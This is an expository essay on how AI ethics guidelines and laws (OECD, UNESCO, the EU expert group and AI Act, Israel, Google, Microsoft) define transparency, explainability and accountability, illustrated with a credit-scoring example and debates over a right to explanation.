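# How AI ethics guidelines define transparency, explainability and accountability

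## What AI ethics guidelines are and why they ask for transparency

An AI ethics guideline is a published statement of principles for building or using artificial intelligence. Most guidelines have no legal force. Governments, companies, universities, campaign groups and international bodies have issued at least two hundred of them, most since 2016. They list similar principles, such as fairness, privacy, safety, accountability and, almost always, transparency. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 documents and found transparency in 86 per cent of them, more often than any other principle. The documents differ on what should be made transparent and to whom.

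### Who issues them, and with what force

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, gathered 200 documents from 37 countries and sorted them by type of author. Governments wrote 24 per cent, private companies 24, campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations 17, non-profit bodies 16 and academic institutions 12.5. The team worked in five European languages, and the sample is skewed towards Western Europe and North America, which produced about two-thirds of the documents. Africa produced one. Only eleven came from China, and academic institutions wrote five of those, a far larger share than in the whole sample. The Chinese guidelines discussed in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* include a set of governance principles from the government, as well as the *Beijing AI Principles* and an industry pledge, which private-sector bodies issued with official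 endorsement.

Two international texts come up in almost any discussion of definitions. One is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 governments. More than fifty experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities worked on its principles before the governments adopted them. The other is the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021.

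Standards organisations write for a narrower audience of engineers and compliance officers who have to produce the paperwork. According to *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 promotes transparency through structured documentation and records that an auditor can check, while the risk framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, stresses interpretability, traceability and documentation.

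Very few AI ethics guidelines are legally binding. Lawyers call such documents soft law, meaning rules that people may have political or commercial reasons to follow but that no court will enforce as such. An OECD recommendation is a "political commitment", and the governments adhering to it are expected to do their best to follow it. UNESCO's member states apply its recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues read, 98 per cent offered non-binding guidance and only 4.5 per cent proposed binding regulation (a few did both). Many of their authors had no power to legislate, but even among the government documents only 18.7 per cent proposed binding rules.

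Soft law varies in how enforceable it is, and the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), compiled by the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, classifies 173 guidelines on that basis. A recommendation is addressed to others, as when an expert panel advises a government. A voluntary commitment is a promise about the issuer's own conduct, with no stated penalty for breaking it. A "binding agreement" comes from an issuer that can punish a breach, for instance a certifier that can revoke its certificate or a company whose ombudsperson can at least question a decision. Few of the 173 guidelines indicated any oversight or enforcement mechanism.

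The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace*, wrote that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims". Other critics suspect that organisations adopted principles to avoid regulation. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI governance, reports that in many cases organisations used their in-house principles as an argument against hard law, a practice the legal scholar Elettra Bietti discussed as "ethics washing". Many companies with principles also lobbied for self-regulation, which is good evidence that they preferred it but weaker evidence that they did not mean the principles. Corrêa and colleagues allow that many of the promises are perhaps genuine.

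Whether or not the promises are genuine, they do not reliably change what developers publish. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared guidelines with model cards, the short fact sheets that developers release with their models. Nearly all the guidelines required developers to say how, and for whom, a model generates explanations, but none of the model cards contained any information on explainability.

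### From principles to law, 2016 to 2026

A few documents are older than the boom. Jobin and colleagues list an ethics policy from an Icelandic research institute dated August 2015 and a position paper from the Greens in the European Parliament dated November 2016. In early 2017, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence each published principles. Sage, a British accounting software company, published five principles that June.

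Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone. Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in the documents from 2014, but by 2018 it was the most cited. Corrêa and colleagues suggest possible causes, including the 2016 reporting on racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that these events caused the shift.

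In 2019, guidelines began to come from more official bodies. In April the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of independent experts appointed by the European Commission, published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which lists transparency as one of seven requirements. The OECD's governments adopted their recommendation in May, and the leaders of the G20 countries welcomed principles drawn from it in June. UNESCO adopted its own recommendation in 2021. The OECD revised its text in 2023 and again in 2024, partly to take account of generative AI, and the recommendation now has 47 adherents.

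Meanwhile the European Union had begun to legislate. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, the Act was published in July 2024, and an amendment in 2026 postponed some of its deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules for many high-risk uses, including credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027, and the whole Act should be in effect by August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply.

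The AI Act adopted some guideline wording almost unchanged. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and Article 3 of the Act uses the same phrase. Such a definition matters because it determines which products a law covers. The OECD says that the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations also use its definition in their laws, frameworks or guidance.

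The ethical principles have less legal force because they appear in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons but create no duties by themselves. *Recital 27* restates all seven of the expert group's principles, including transparency, but calls them "non-binding". The passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 7* says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the expert group's guidelines into account. A judge may therefore use the 2019 guidelines to interpret an unclear article of the Act, but nobody can sue a company for breaching them.

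### Why AI systems are hard to see into

The guidelines give several reasons for wanting transparency, and UNESCO's text gives the fullest account. According to UNESCO, without transparency people may be unable to challenge a decision based on an AI system's output, which can infringe their right to a fair trial and an effective remedy. UNESCO also says that liability law needs transparency to work, and that transparency allows public scrutiny, which can reduce corruption and discrimination. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cautions that the word "transparency" sounds good before anyone has said what it is for, because English and many other languages treat knowing as a kind of seeing.

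All these reasons assume that there is something people cannot see. Suppose, for example, that a bank refuses someone a personal loan. The bank had passed the details from the applicant's form to an outside company that sells credit scores. That company's model, trained on the records of earlier borrowers, produced a score below the bank's cut-off. In the AI Act's terms, the scoring company is the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom others make an AI-assisted decision, and has never used the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use, and says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular decision.

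Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, argued in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) that this kind of opacity has three sources. Addressing one does little about the others, so it matters which one is causing the opacity.

The plainest obstacle to transparency is deliberate secrecy. A company that scores applicants knows which facts its model uses but chooses not to disclose them, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to prevent applicants from gaming the formula, for example by moving money between accounts the week before applying. The remedy is for the company to disclose this information, either voluntarily or under an order. Where publication would do harm, the company can open its files to an inspector bound to confidentiality.

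Burrell's second source of opacity is technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill that most people lack. If the company published everything, the applicant would have several thousand lines of code and a file of numbers, but still would not understand the decision. Further disclosure would not help. Education might, though slowly. A plain-language account of the decision could also help, as could an intermediary, such as a journalist or consumer group, that can read the material on the applicant's behalf.

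A data scientist hired by the applicant would find the code short and unremarkable, because it only describes how the model learns. What the model learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the predictions came out right, and a large model can have billions of them. Burrell gives the example of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network had not divided the task into such steps. Larsson and Heintz similarly argue that discrimination tends to emerge from the way an algorithm and its training data combine, so a review of the code is very unlikely to find it. The candidate remedies for this third source, the complexity of learned models, are technical. The company could use a simpler model, apply a separate method that produces an explanation after the fact, or test how the model's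 scores are distributed across thousands of applicants without examining its inner workings.

The three obstacles to understanding a system can occur separately. A scorecard that adds up points for ten facts about a borrower is simple enough for anyone to follow, but its owner can still keep it secret. Anyone can download the weights of an open research model, yet even its developers may not understand how it works. If a guideline calls for "transparency" without specifying which obstacle to remove, a company can choose whichever is easiest.

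### Who wants to know what

Computer scientists faced the same difficulty. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett and colleagues argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without specifying to whom, and they grouped people by their role in relation to a system. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies those roles to a loan-scoring system much like the one above. It distinguishes the bank teller who enters the data from whoever makes the decision, and the applicant from the earlier borrowers whose repayment records trained the model.

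The applicant would want to know that a score affected the decision, what counted against the application, whether any of the data were wrong, and where to complain. The model's weights would not help with any of this. The bank bought the score and has to judge how far to rely on it, so it wants to know what the score means, how often it is wrong, and for which kinds of borrower. The applicant may not realize that the bank cannot pass on reasons the scoring company never gave it.

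A regulator cares less about this one refusal than about patterns, such as whether people of one ethnic group get lower scores than others with the same repayment history. To find out, the regulator needs data on many decisions and, usually, the legal power to demand them. An auditor working for the regulator or the bank would want the most access: the model, the test results, and the records of how the company built it. The public, including reporters and researchers, has an interest in knowing that banks use such scores, how well the scores work, and who is responsible when they fail.

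A rival scoring company could copy the product if it read the auditor's file, and it can also read anything released to the public. The training data contain the debts of earlier borrowers, who would prefer to keep them private.

### The terms, and the quarrel over them

*Transparency*, in the broadest sense, means making information about an AI system or its use available. A report on "algorithmic transparency" cited by Larsson and Heintz lists seven things to address, only one of which is the algorithm. The others include data, goals, outcomes and usage. *Notice*, the most modest form, means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one was used in a decision about them. The bank gives notice when its letter mentions the score.

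*Explainability* is the ability to tell a person how or why a system reached a particular output, for example that the applicant's debts were too high for the stated income. *Interpretability* is how far a person can understand a model's workings or the meaning of its output. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. *Traceability* means keeping records of data, design choices and outputs so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. *Accountability* means that an identifiable party has to answer for the system and face consequences. If the score was wrong, that party could be the bank, the scoring company or both.

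These are working definitions, and the documents disagree about nearly every one. They also disagree about which terms include which others. *Recital 27* treats traceability, explainability and notice as parts of transparency. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) presents a taxonomy by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton in which transparency is part of explainability. The OECD's 2024 revision placed traceability under accountability.

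Some of these differences are only about how terms are classified, but the disagreements over audience have practical results. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* proposes to call a system explainable if at least the experts in the relevant field can understand its reasons. *Model Cards Revisited* says explainability requires justifications that people without AI expertise can follow. Suppose a credit-scoring company sends a bank a report that only a credit analyst can understand. The report would meet the first definition, but the loan applicant could reasonably say it fails the second.

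## Transparency as something owed to affected people and the public

Under some guidelines, people have a claim to know why a decision went against them, and the public has a claim to examine the systems that have power over it. The main examples are UNESCO's 2021 recommendation and the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, and campaign groups have written stricter versions. By this standard, a company can publish a great deal and still not be transparent if it gives a rejected loan applicant no reasons that a layperson can use.

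### UNESCO: reasons, and someone to complain to

UNESCO treats transparency and explainability together in paragraphs 37 to 41 of its recommendation, and calls them "often essential preconditions" for respecting human rights. Besides its arguments about fair trials and liability, UNESCO warns in paragraph 37 that a lack of transparency limits the areas in which people can legally use an AI system.

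Paragraph 38 says people should be fully informed when an AI system makes or informs a decision, so the bank should disclose its use of the system even if a loan officer made the final decision. People should then be able to request explanatory information. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also have access to the reasons for it and be able to put their case to "a designated staff member" with the authority to review and correct it. In the loan example, a bank employee can reverse the refusal, but only the scoring company can correct the score, and UNESCO does not say which of them is "the relevant AI actor" when two companies share a decision.

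Paragraph 39 of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence says that transparency should give each audience the information appropriate to it. This can include the factors behind a specific prediction, and whether safety or fairness measures are in place. The paragraph goes further than most official texts by adding that, where there are serious threats to human rights, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". It does not specify whether the developer would share them with the public or only with an inspector. The OECD, by contrast, says that transparency does not generally extend to source code.

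Paragraph 40 of the UNESCO text defines explainability as making a system's outcome intelligible. It also requires that people can understand the input, output and functioning of "each algorithmic building block", and how each block contributes to the outcome. In a credit-scoring product, the blocks might be a step that fills in missing income figures, a model that estimates the risk of default, and a rule that turns the estimate into a score. An engineer can say what each block passes to the next, but this does not make the model any easier to follow if it is a large neural network. UNESCO does not say how small a block can be, and no company could comply if every weight counted as one.

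The same paragraph says that a meaningful explanation should accompany a decision, without anyone having to request it, unless the effect on "the end user" is short-lived, easy to undo or otherwise minor. Without that explanation, the outcome does not count as transparent. "End user" is a poor choice of words, since the bank, not the applicant, uses the scoring system. The drafters probably meant affected people in general, because paragraph 38 refers to "people" and "individuals", but a company could read the text narrowly.

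According to a 2023 United Nations report that draws on UNESCO and the EU expert group, people who know the specific reasons for using AI can exercise their rights to due process and to a defence.

### The EU expert group: data, system and business models

PANELFIT's *Transparency* quotes the opening sentence of Section 1.4 of the expert group's guidelines, which names "the data, the system and the business models" as the three things to make transparent. The section then divides the requirement into traceability, explainability and communication.

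Traceability means that developers document their datasets, how they gathered and labelled the data, the algorithms they used and the decisions the system made. An applicant scored by the system will probably never read these records. But if the score was wrong because the company had merged two people's files, an investigator could use the records to find the error and prevent similar ones.

Explainability covers the people around the system as well as the system itself. Anyone whose life an AI system significantly affects should be able to demand a suitable explanation of how it reaches decisions. The explanation should be timely and fit the expertise of whoever asks, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The credit analyst's report might therefore suit the bank but not the applicant. The organisation should also explain how far the system shapes its decisions, how the system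 was designed and why it uses the system. The group calls this business model transparency. The bank, for example, would explain why it buys scores and how much weight a low score carries against a loan officer's own judgement.

Communication mostly means informing people about the AI system. The system should not present itself as human, and people should be able to choose to deal with a human instead where fundamental rights require it. Practitioners or end users should also learn what the system can and cannot do, including how accurate it is.

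The European Commission credits the guidelines with contributing to its approach to AI, and recital 27 of the AI Act condenses section 1.4 into a single sentence. Transparency there means "appropriate traceability and explainability", making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, telling deployers about its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected persons "about their rights". The recital keeps all three parts of section 1.4 but omits business models and the option of dealing with a human. It adds affected persons, whom the group's passage on communication had left out, but being told one's rights does not mean being told the reasons for a refusal. The detailed information goes to the deployer, in this case the bank.

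The Act also gives people a binding right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, arguably contains a similar right. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that such rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning do not match.

### Explicability

The expert group linked transparency to a principle it called explicability. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the group, and Josh Cowls gave the standard account of the term in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They compared 47 principles from six documents and found that most fitted the four traditional principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. Demands for transparency, intelligibility and accountability did not fit, so Floridi and Cowls grouped them under a fifth principle, explicability,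 which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

The applicant needs to know both how the score was produced and who is responsible for it. An explanation is of little use if the bank and the scoring company blame each other, and a responsible manager's name doesn't much help someone who has no idea what went wrong. Floridi and Cowls also thought their other four principles depended on explicability, since nobody can judge whether a system is just without some understanding of what it does.

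But because "explicability" covers both questions, a company can report progress on it after building a better explanation tool, even if nobody has become more answerable. According to Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, the principle's moral status, its purpose and the recipients of the explanations remain unsettled. Cheon proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. The duty gives people affected by a decision grounds for trusting it. It also protects the decision-maker's autonomy, because a loan officer, for example, has little choice but to obey a score they cannot make sense of.

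### Stricter versions from campaign groups

Civil-society texts make similar demands with fewer qualifications. The *Toronto Declaration* (2018), launched by Amnesty International and the digital rights organisation Access Now, is mainly about discrimination, but it also calls on governments to disclose where they use machine learning and to explain in clear and accessible terms how the systems reach decisions. It says governments should avoid "black box" systems that cannot meet meaningful standards of accountability and transparency, and should not use them at all where the risk is high.

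The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from a coalition called The Public Voice, give every individual a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them. This includes the factors, logic and techniques that produced the outcome, and the right as written has no exception for trade secrets. A separate clause requires that the public know which institution is responsible for a system. The difference in tone from UNESCO is probably partly because the coalition did not need dozens of governments to agree.

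### Why people need reasons

In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a model for identifying weak teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) uses the case to argue that people in this position have a moral right to reasons. The right protects what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt one's conduct to their rules. Without knowing what went into a score, a teacher cannot point out a data error that lowered it or work out what to do differently to keep the job next year. Contesting decisions and planning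 ahead depend on each other, because a plan that takes years only makes sense if the planner can get mistakes corrected. People also need reasons to help decide what the rules should be, because it is hard to comment on a proposed regulation without knowing what it is for.

Even an interest this important is a right only if it passes three tests. The interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat, explanations must protect it better than the alternatives would, and the burden of providing them must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including courts, welfare offices and private firms that control goods people need, such as credit. The right does not cover low-stakes decisions.

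Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing would not protect most people as well as explanations would, though it may take fewer resources to provide. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on the personality test. Behm had earlier been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though nobody had explained the rejections. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants would not have recognised a personality test as grounds for a complaint.

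Some employers make the doubtful assumption that a credit score shows whether someone is trustworthy. A rejected candidate who learns only that their credit score counted against them cannot see this weak step in the reasoning. They also need to know why the employer thought the score was relevant. Vredenburgh calls this a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, people need a causal explanation, which describes what someone generally has to do to get the result they want.

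A simple explanation of an algorithm's decision may be too inaccurate to act on, an accurate one may be unreadable, and writing a different one for each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes explaining the general rules and providing free experts to help people apply them, much as welfare offices have provided caseworkers. The Australian government once used an algorithm to find people who had received too much in benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so a fruit picker who earned nothing in winter appeared to have had winter wages and received a demand for repayment. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case.

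That example suits the argument unusually well, because the fault was a single piece of arithmetic that can be explained in one sentence. The decisions of a model trained on millions of loans may have no explanation that short. Vredenburgh accepts that some systems allow only very abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and argues that what the right requires depends on what is at stake. When a system imposes serious harms or allocates things people are entitled to, the right forbids a procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with it, a position close to that of the *Toronto Declaration*. When a system allocates benefits such as jobs among many competing applicants, a more abstract explanation can be enough. An explanation is also no use on its own, because someone who learns why the state stopped their benefits still needs an appeals process to get them back.

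### Whether a machine has reasons to give

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, objects that this asks automated systems for reasons, which they do not have. Suppose a lender turns down a mortgage application and says the applicant's lack of a long loan history made the difference. The applicant may reasonably ask why it mattered. A long record of borrowing may show that someone handles credit responsibly. Or it may only go along with being well off, in which case the rule is arguably less fair and may entrench inequality. To judge the decision, the applicant needs to know the reason for using that factor. But Taylor compares asking an algorithm for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you, because only agents have reasons.

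Taylor also objects that with complex systems it may be impossible to establish reliably which facts made a difference, and that taking the demand seriously would make the right burdensome, because banks, hospitals and governments would face far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever did. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, so that if a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to object to it, whatever the reasons.

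The point about clouds is true, but Vredenburgh's right is a claim on the institution and does not require the machine to have reasons. People at the bank bought the score, accepted loan history as a factor and set the cut-off, and they can say why. They may answer that loan history predicted default and they looked no further. That may be a poor reason, but the applicant can challenge it. Taylor anticipates this objection and replies that organisations usually hide their reasons too. They often do, but secrecy is a policy they can change, and Taylor concedes that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it abandoned that policy.

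Outcome statistics also reveal little about individual cases. An applicant cannot learn from equal approval rates across ethnic groups that the scoring company confused them with somebody else, and Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve individual autonomy. The technical worry remains, however. If nobody can find out which facts moved the score, the bank can defend relying on the system as a whole but not on those facts.

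Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that an explanation must be true and checkable to support self-advocacy. In some settings, the decision-maker discovers what matters only along the way, as when a company hires for a kind of job that has not existed before. They argue that insisting on true and checkable explanations in these settings makes decisions less accurate, whether a human or a machine makes them. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation by itself, although legality, fairness or trust may still require a full explanation in particular cases. The argument seems stronger for hiring than for consumer loans, where the lender knows in advance what it is trying to predict. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, appeal to trust to defend the right.

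In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject most forms of the right as unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare to support something as weighty as a right. It is hard to know how rare these cases are, because people who were never given a reason often do not know they have grounds to complain.

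### What the public is owed

Even if every applicant received a good explanation, the public might still not know whether the system was acceptable. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives the example of "Catch and Revoke", a policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool searched foreign students' social media for signs of support for designated terrorist groups, and officials could then cancel their visas. News outlets reported 1,400 cancellations in the first month and a half. The government did not show the students the evidence against them or say how it was using the tool.

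Suppose the tool had told each student which post to delete. This would be a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have to change for the decision to go the other way. The student might get the visa back, but nobody would have learned how officials defined support for terrorism or how often the tool was wrong. Pamuk argues that such explanations can even increase the state's power. Governments already use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Parents who learned from such a system that they must move house or get mental health treatment to keep their child would have little choice but to try, and no way to question the advice.

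Pamuk argues that publishing all the technical details would not solve this either, because it would mostly empower the AI experts who can read them. The public needs a justification of the whole system. The government should explain, in language people can follow, why the system distributes benefits and burdens as it does, and defend that distribution by standards reached through politics. The expert group similarly asks for an organisation's reasons for using a system, but Pamuk wants citizens to be able to use the answer together to contest the system and hold officials responsible for it.

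### The exceptions in the texts

The official documents promise less transparency than their strongest sentences suggest. In paragraph 38, just before listing what people should be told, UNESCO says that the level of transparency should be "appropriate to the context and impact", because transparency may need to be balanced against principles such as privacy, safety and security. Some balancing is plainly right, at least to protect the earlier borrowers whose debts are in the training data. But the paragraph does not specify who does the balancing, and in practice whoever holds the information will do it first.

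Paragraph 11 of the recommendation requires any restriction of human rights to have a lawful basis and to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A ministry might refuse on security grounds to say why it had stopped someone's benefits. If withholding the reasons restricts a human right, which the ministry would probably dispute, the refusal would have to meet these conditions, and inconvenience alone would not justify it.

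The expert group's main exception to transparency protects commercial information. Its accountability requirement includes auditability, which means letting auditors assess algorithms, data and design. The group says this does not necessarily mean that information about business models and intellectual property must always be openly available. Yet section 1.4 lists business models among the things to make transparent. The two passages are compatible if section 1.4 is about an organisation's reasons for using a system and the auditability passage is about commercial detail. The bank would then tell the applicant why it relies on scores, and the scoring company would show its formula only to an auditor, in confidence. The guidelines do not state this explicitly, and a company could cite the auditability passage to justify telling the applicant nothing.

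The group also accepts that more explainability can mean less accuracy, and it asks for explainable decisions only "to the extent possible". Where nobody can explain why a model produced an output, the group allows other measures instead, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do. The applicant would then be assured that someone else could check the system, but would not be told why they were refused.

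## Transparency as useful information with proprietary material held back

UNESCO and the expert group treat the limits on transparency as exceptions, whereas the OECD's governments built them into their definition. They consider an organisation transparent if it gives people information they can use, in proportion to what is at stake, and it can normally keep its source code and datasets private. The Israeli government, Microsoft and IBM take a similar position. Google did too until 2025, when it dropped the subject from its principles.

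### OECD Principle 1.3, clause by clause

Principle 1.3 applies to "AI actors", whom the OECD defines as those with an active role in a system's life cycle, including organisations that deploy or operate it. In the loan example, the scoring company and the bank are both AI actors. Each should follow the principle according to its role, but the principle does not specify which of them should give the applicant an explanation.

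AI actors should give people "meaningful information" that is "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art". These qualifiers apply to all four clauses that follow. "Appropriate to the context" lets a music app tell a listener much less about why it chose the next song than a bank tells a rejected applicant about its decision. "Consistent with the state of art" presumably means that companies don't have to give explanations nobody yet knows how to produce, but should give better ones as methods improve.

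Clause i is about general understanding of AI systems, including their capabilities and limitations. The scoring company might publish how often its scores are wrong, and for which kinds of borrower.

Under clause ii, which covers notice, AI actors should make "stakeholders" aware of their interactions with AI systems, including at work. Stakeholders include anyone an AI system affects, even indirectly, so the applicant is one. Under the OECD's commentary on the principle, notice also covers the use of AI in a prediction, recommendation or decision, so it applies even though the applicant never uses the system.

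Under the duty to explain in clause iii, people affected by an output should get plain information on the "sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind it, "where feasible and useful". Because of the "and/or", a bank could tell an applicant that high debts and a missed payment counted against them without saying how the model combined the two.

Under clause iv, people harmed by an output should get information that enables them to challenge it. This clause omits the qualifier "where feasible and useful". Even if nobody can explain the score, the bank still owes a rejected applicant information they can use in a challenge, such as the data the scoring company held about them, which they can check for mistakes.

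### What the 2024 revision changed

The OECD's governments left the opening words of the principle alone in May 2024 and rewrote three of the four clauses.

| Clause | 2019 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| i | General understanding of AI systems | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| ii | Awareness of interactions with AI, including at work | Unchanged |
| iii | Information that lets affected people understand the outcome | Plain information on data sources, factors, processes and/or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
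| iv | Plain information on the factors and the logic, so that people harmed by an outcome can challenge it | Information that lets them challenge the output |

The OECD's 2019 text provided for a plain account of factors and logic only for people adversely affected by an AI system. The current text extends this to everyone an output affects, including applicants whose loans were approved, but only where feasible. Read literally, the change leaves rejected applicants slightly worse off, because a bank can say that listing the factors is not feasible. The wording also supports a more generous reading, in which clause iv still entitles applicants to whatever information they need to challenge the score, so the bank must provide the factors if they cannot contest it without them.

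The revision also added "content" to the outputs that clause iii covers, which brings in text and images from generative AI. Listing the factors behind a chatbot's paragraph is much harder than listing those behind a credit score. That may be why the drafters added the condition, although the OECD (2024) does not give this reason in the review that preceded the revision. It concluded that the principle "could benefit from some clarifications" about what information AI actors should provide.

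### The OECD's reasons

The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, starts with telling people when AI is being used, which should be done in proportion to the importance of the interaction. The OECD adds that the spread of AI into more products may affect how desirable, effective or feasible disclosure is. For example, people learn very little from a label saying that an app uses AI if nearly every app does.

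For the OECD, transparency also means enabling people to understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates, so that consumers, for example, can make better choices. But transparency "does not in general extend" to source code, other proprietary code or proprietary datasets, because these may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and may be intellectual property, including trade secrets.

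Neither is a good reason to refuse an inspector who can read code and is bound to confidentiality. The words "in general" also allow exceptions. The OECD does not name any, but UNESCO mentions serious threats to human rights.

The OECD's other concern is that making a system explainable could make it less accurate. A model that people can follow may have to use only a few variables, which could be too few for a complicated problem. If the scoring company cut its model from several hundred variables to ten, it might turn away more people who would have repaid. The OECD says only that this loss of accuracy may occur for some types of system, and whether simpler models are less accurate is an empirical question.

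Explanations may also harm privacy or security. The OECD does not elaborate, but a bank that explained a loan refusal by comparing the applicant with an earlier borrower could reveal that borrower's debts. Finally, explanations add complexity and expense, which could put small and medium-sized firms at a "disproportionate disadvantage".

For these reasons the OECD offers companies a choice of explanations. Companies "may consider" giving the main factors in a decision, the factors that determined it, or the data, logic or algorithm behind it. They could also explain why two similar-looking cases came out differently. For instance, two applicants might have the same salary and debts, but one had opened four credit cards in the previous month. Such an explanation is short and easy to check, and it reveals very little of the formula.

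### Israel's version

Governments outside the OECD, including those of Singapore, Brazil and Egypt, have also adhered to its recommendation. Adherents write their own policies, some of which give more weight to cost than the OECD does.

*Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, adapts the OECD principles for the private sector. The ministry accepts that arbitrary or mistaken decisions by an AI system might go unnoticed without some insight into them. But it warns that broad duties to explain "might be technically complex and financially onerous" and could inhibit innovation. It also says developers and deployers have "legitimate concerns" about their intellectual property.

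The ministry's transparency principle applies "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases". Companies should tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and when AI contributes to a decision about them, and give them an explanation they can understand. The factors to weigh include the impact of the decision, intellectual property and technological limitations.

The ministry's transparency principle is weaker than the OECD's Principle 1.3 in three ways. The OECD applies "where feasible and useful" only to explanations, but the ministry makes even notice depend on what is possible. Notice doesn't seem to need that exemption, since a bank can mention the score in one sentence of its letter without revealing any secret. The ministry also puts intellectual property in the principle itself rather than in commentary, as the OECD does. Finally, the ministry's principle has no equivalent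 of the OECD's clause iv, on challenging an output.

The ministry prefers to let each sector's regulator decide what is necessary, with rules that reflect the risk, rather than set one rule for every use of AI. A banking regulator could therefore require reasons for loan refusals even if no other regulator required explanations. This makes the policy more flexible than its general wording suggests, but the loan applicant's position then depends on the banking regulator. IAPP's *Proactive caution* describes the policy as Israel's official position on AI, adopted in place of legislation for the time being. The principles are not binding, and the ministry adds that they should not be used as a tool for legal interpretation. They therefore have even less legal force than the expert group's principles have in the EU.

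### Google, Microsoft and IBM

In 2018 Google promised to design AI systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal". It also promised "appropriate transparency and control over the use of data". Google would decide what was relevant and appropriate, but it described its principles as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products.

Google replaced the list in February 2025, and the current *AI Principles* do not mention transparency, explanations or appeal. Google kept a commitment to feedback mechanisms and "appropriate human oversight", and added one to "respecting intellectual property rights". It does not connect intellectual property with transparency, and the phrase may refer to the rights of writers and artists whose work ends up in training data. Because Google dropped the earlier promise, a user who wants an explanation can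 no longer cite the principles in support. This does not prove that Google explains less than it used to, and the company still reports on how it applies its principles.

Microsoft has defined transparency since 2018 with the sentence "AI systems should be understandable", but its account of what people should understand has changed. In *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft wrote that when AI helps make decisions affecting people's lives, it is particularly important that they understand how those decisions were made. Under the same heading on its current page, *Principles and approach*, Microsoft asks how to ensure that people "correctly understand the capabilities of a system". An applicant could understand a scoring system's capabilities without knowing why their own score was low.

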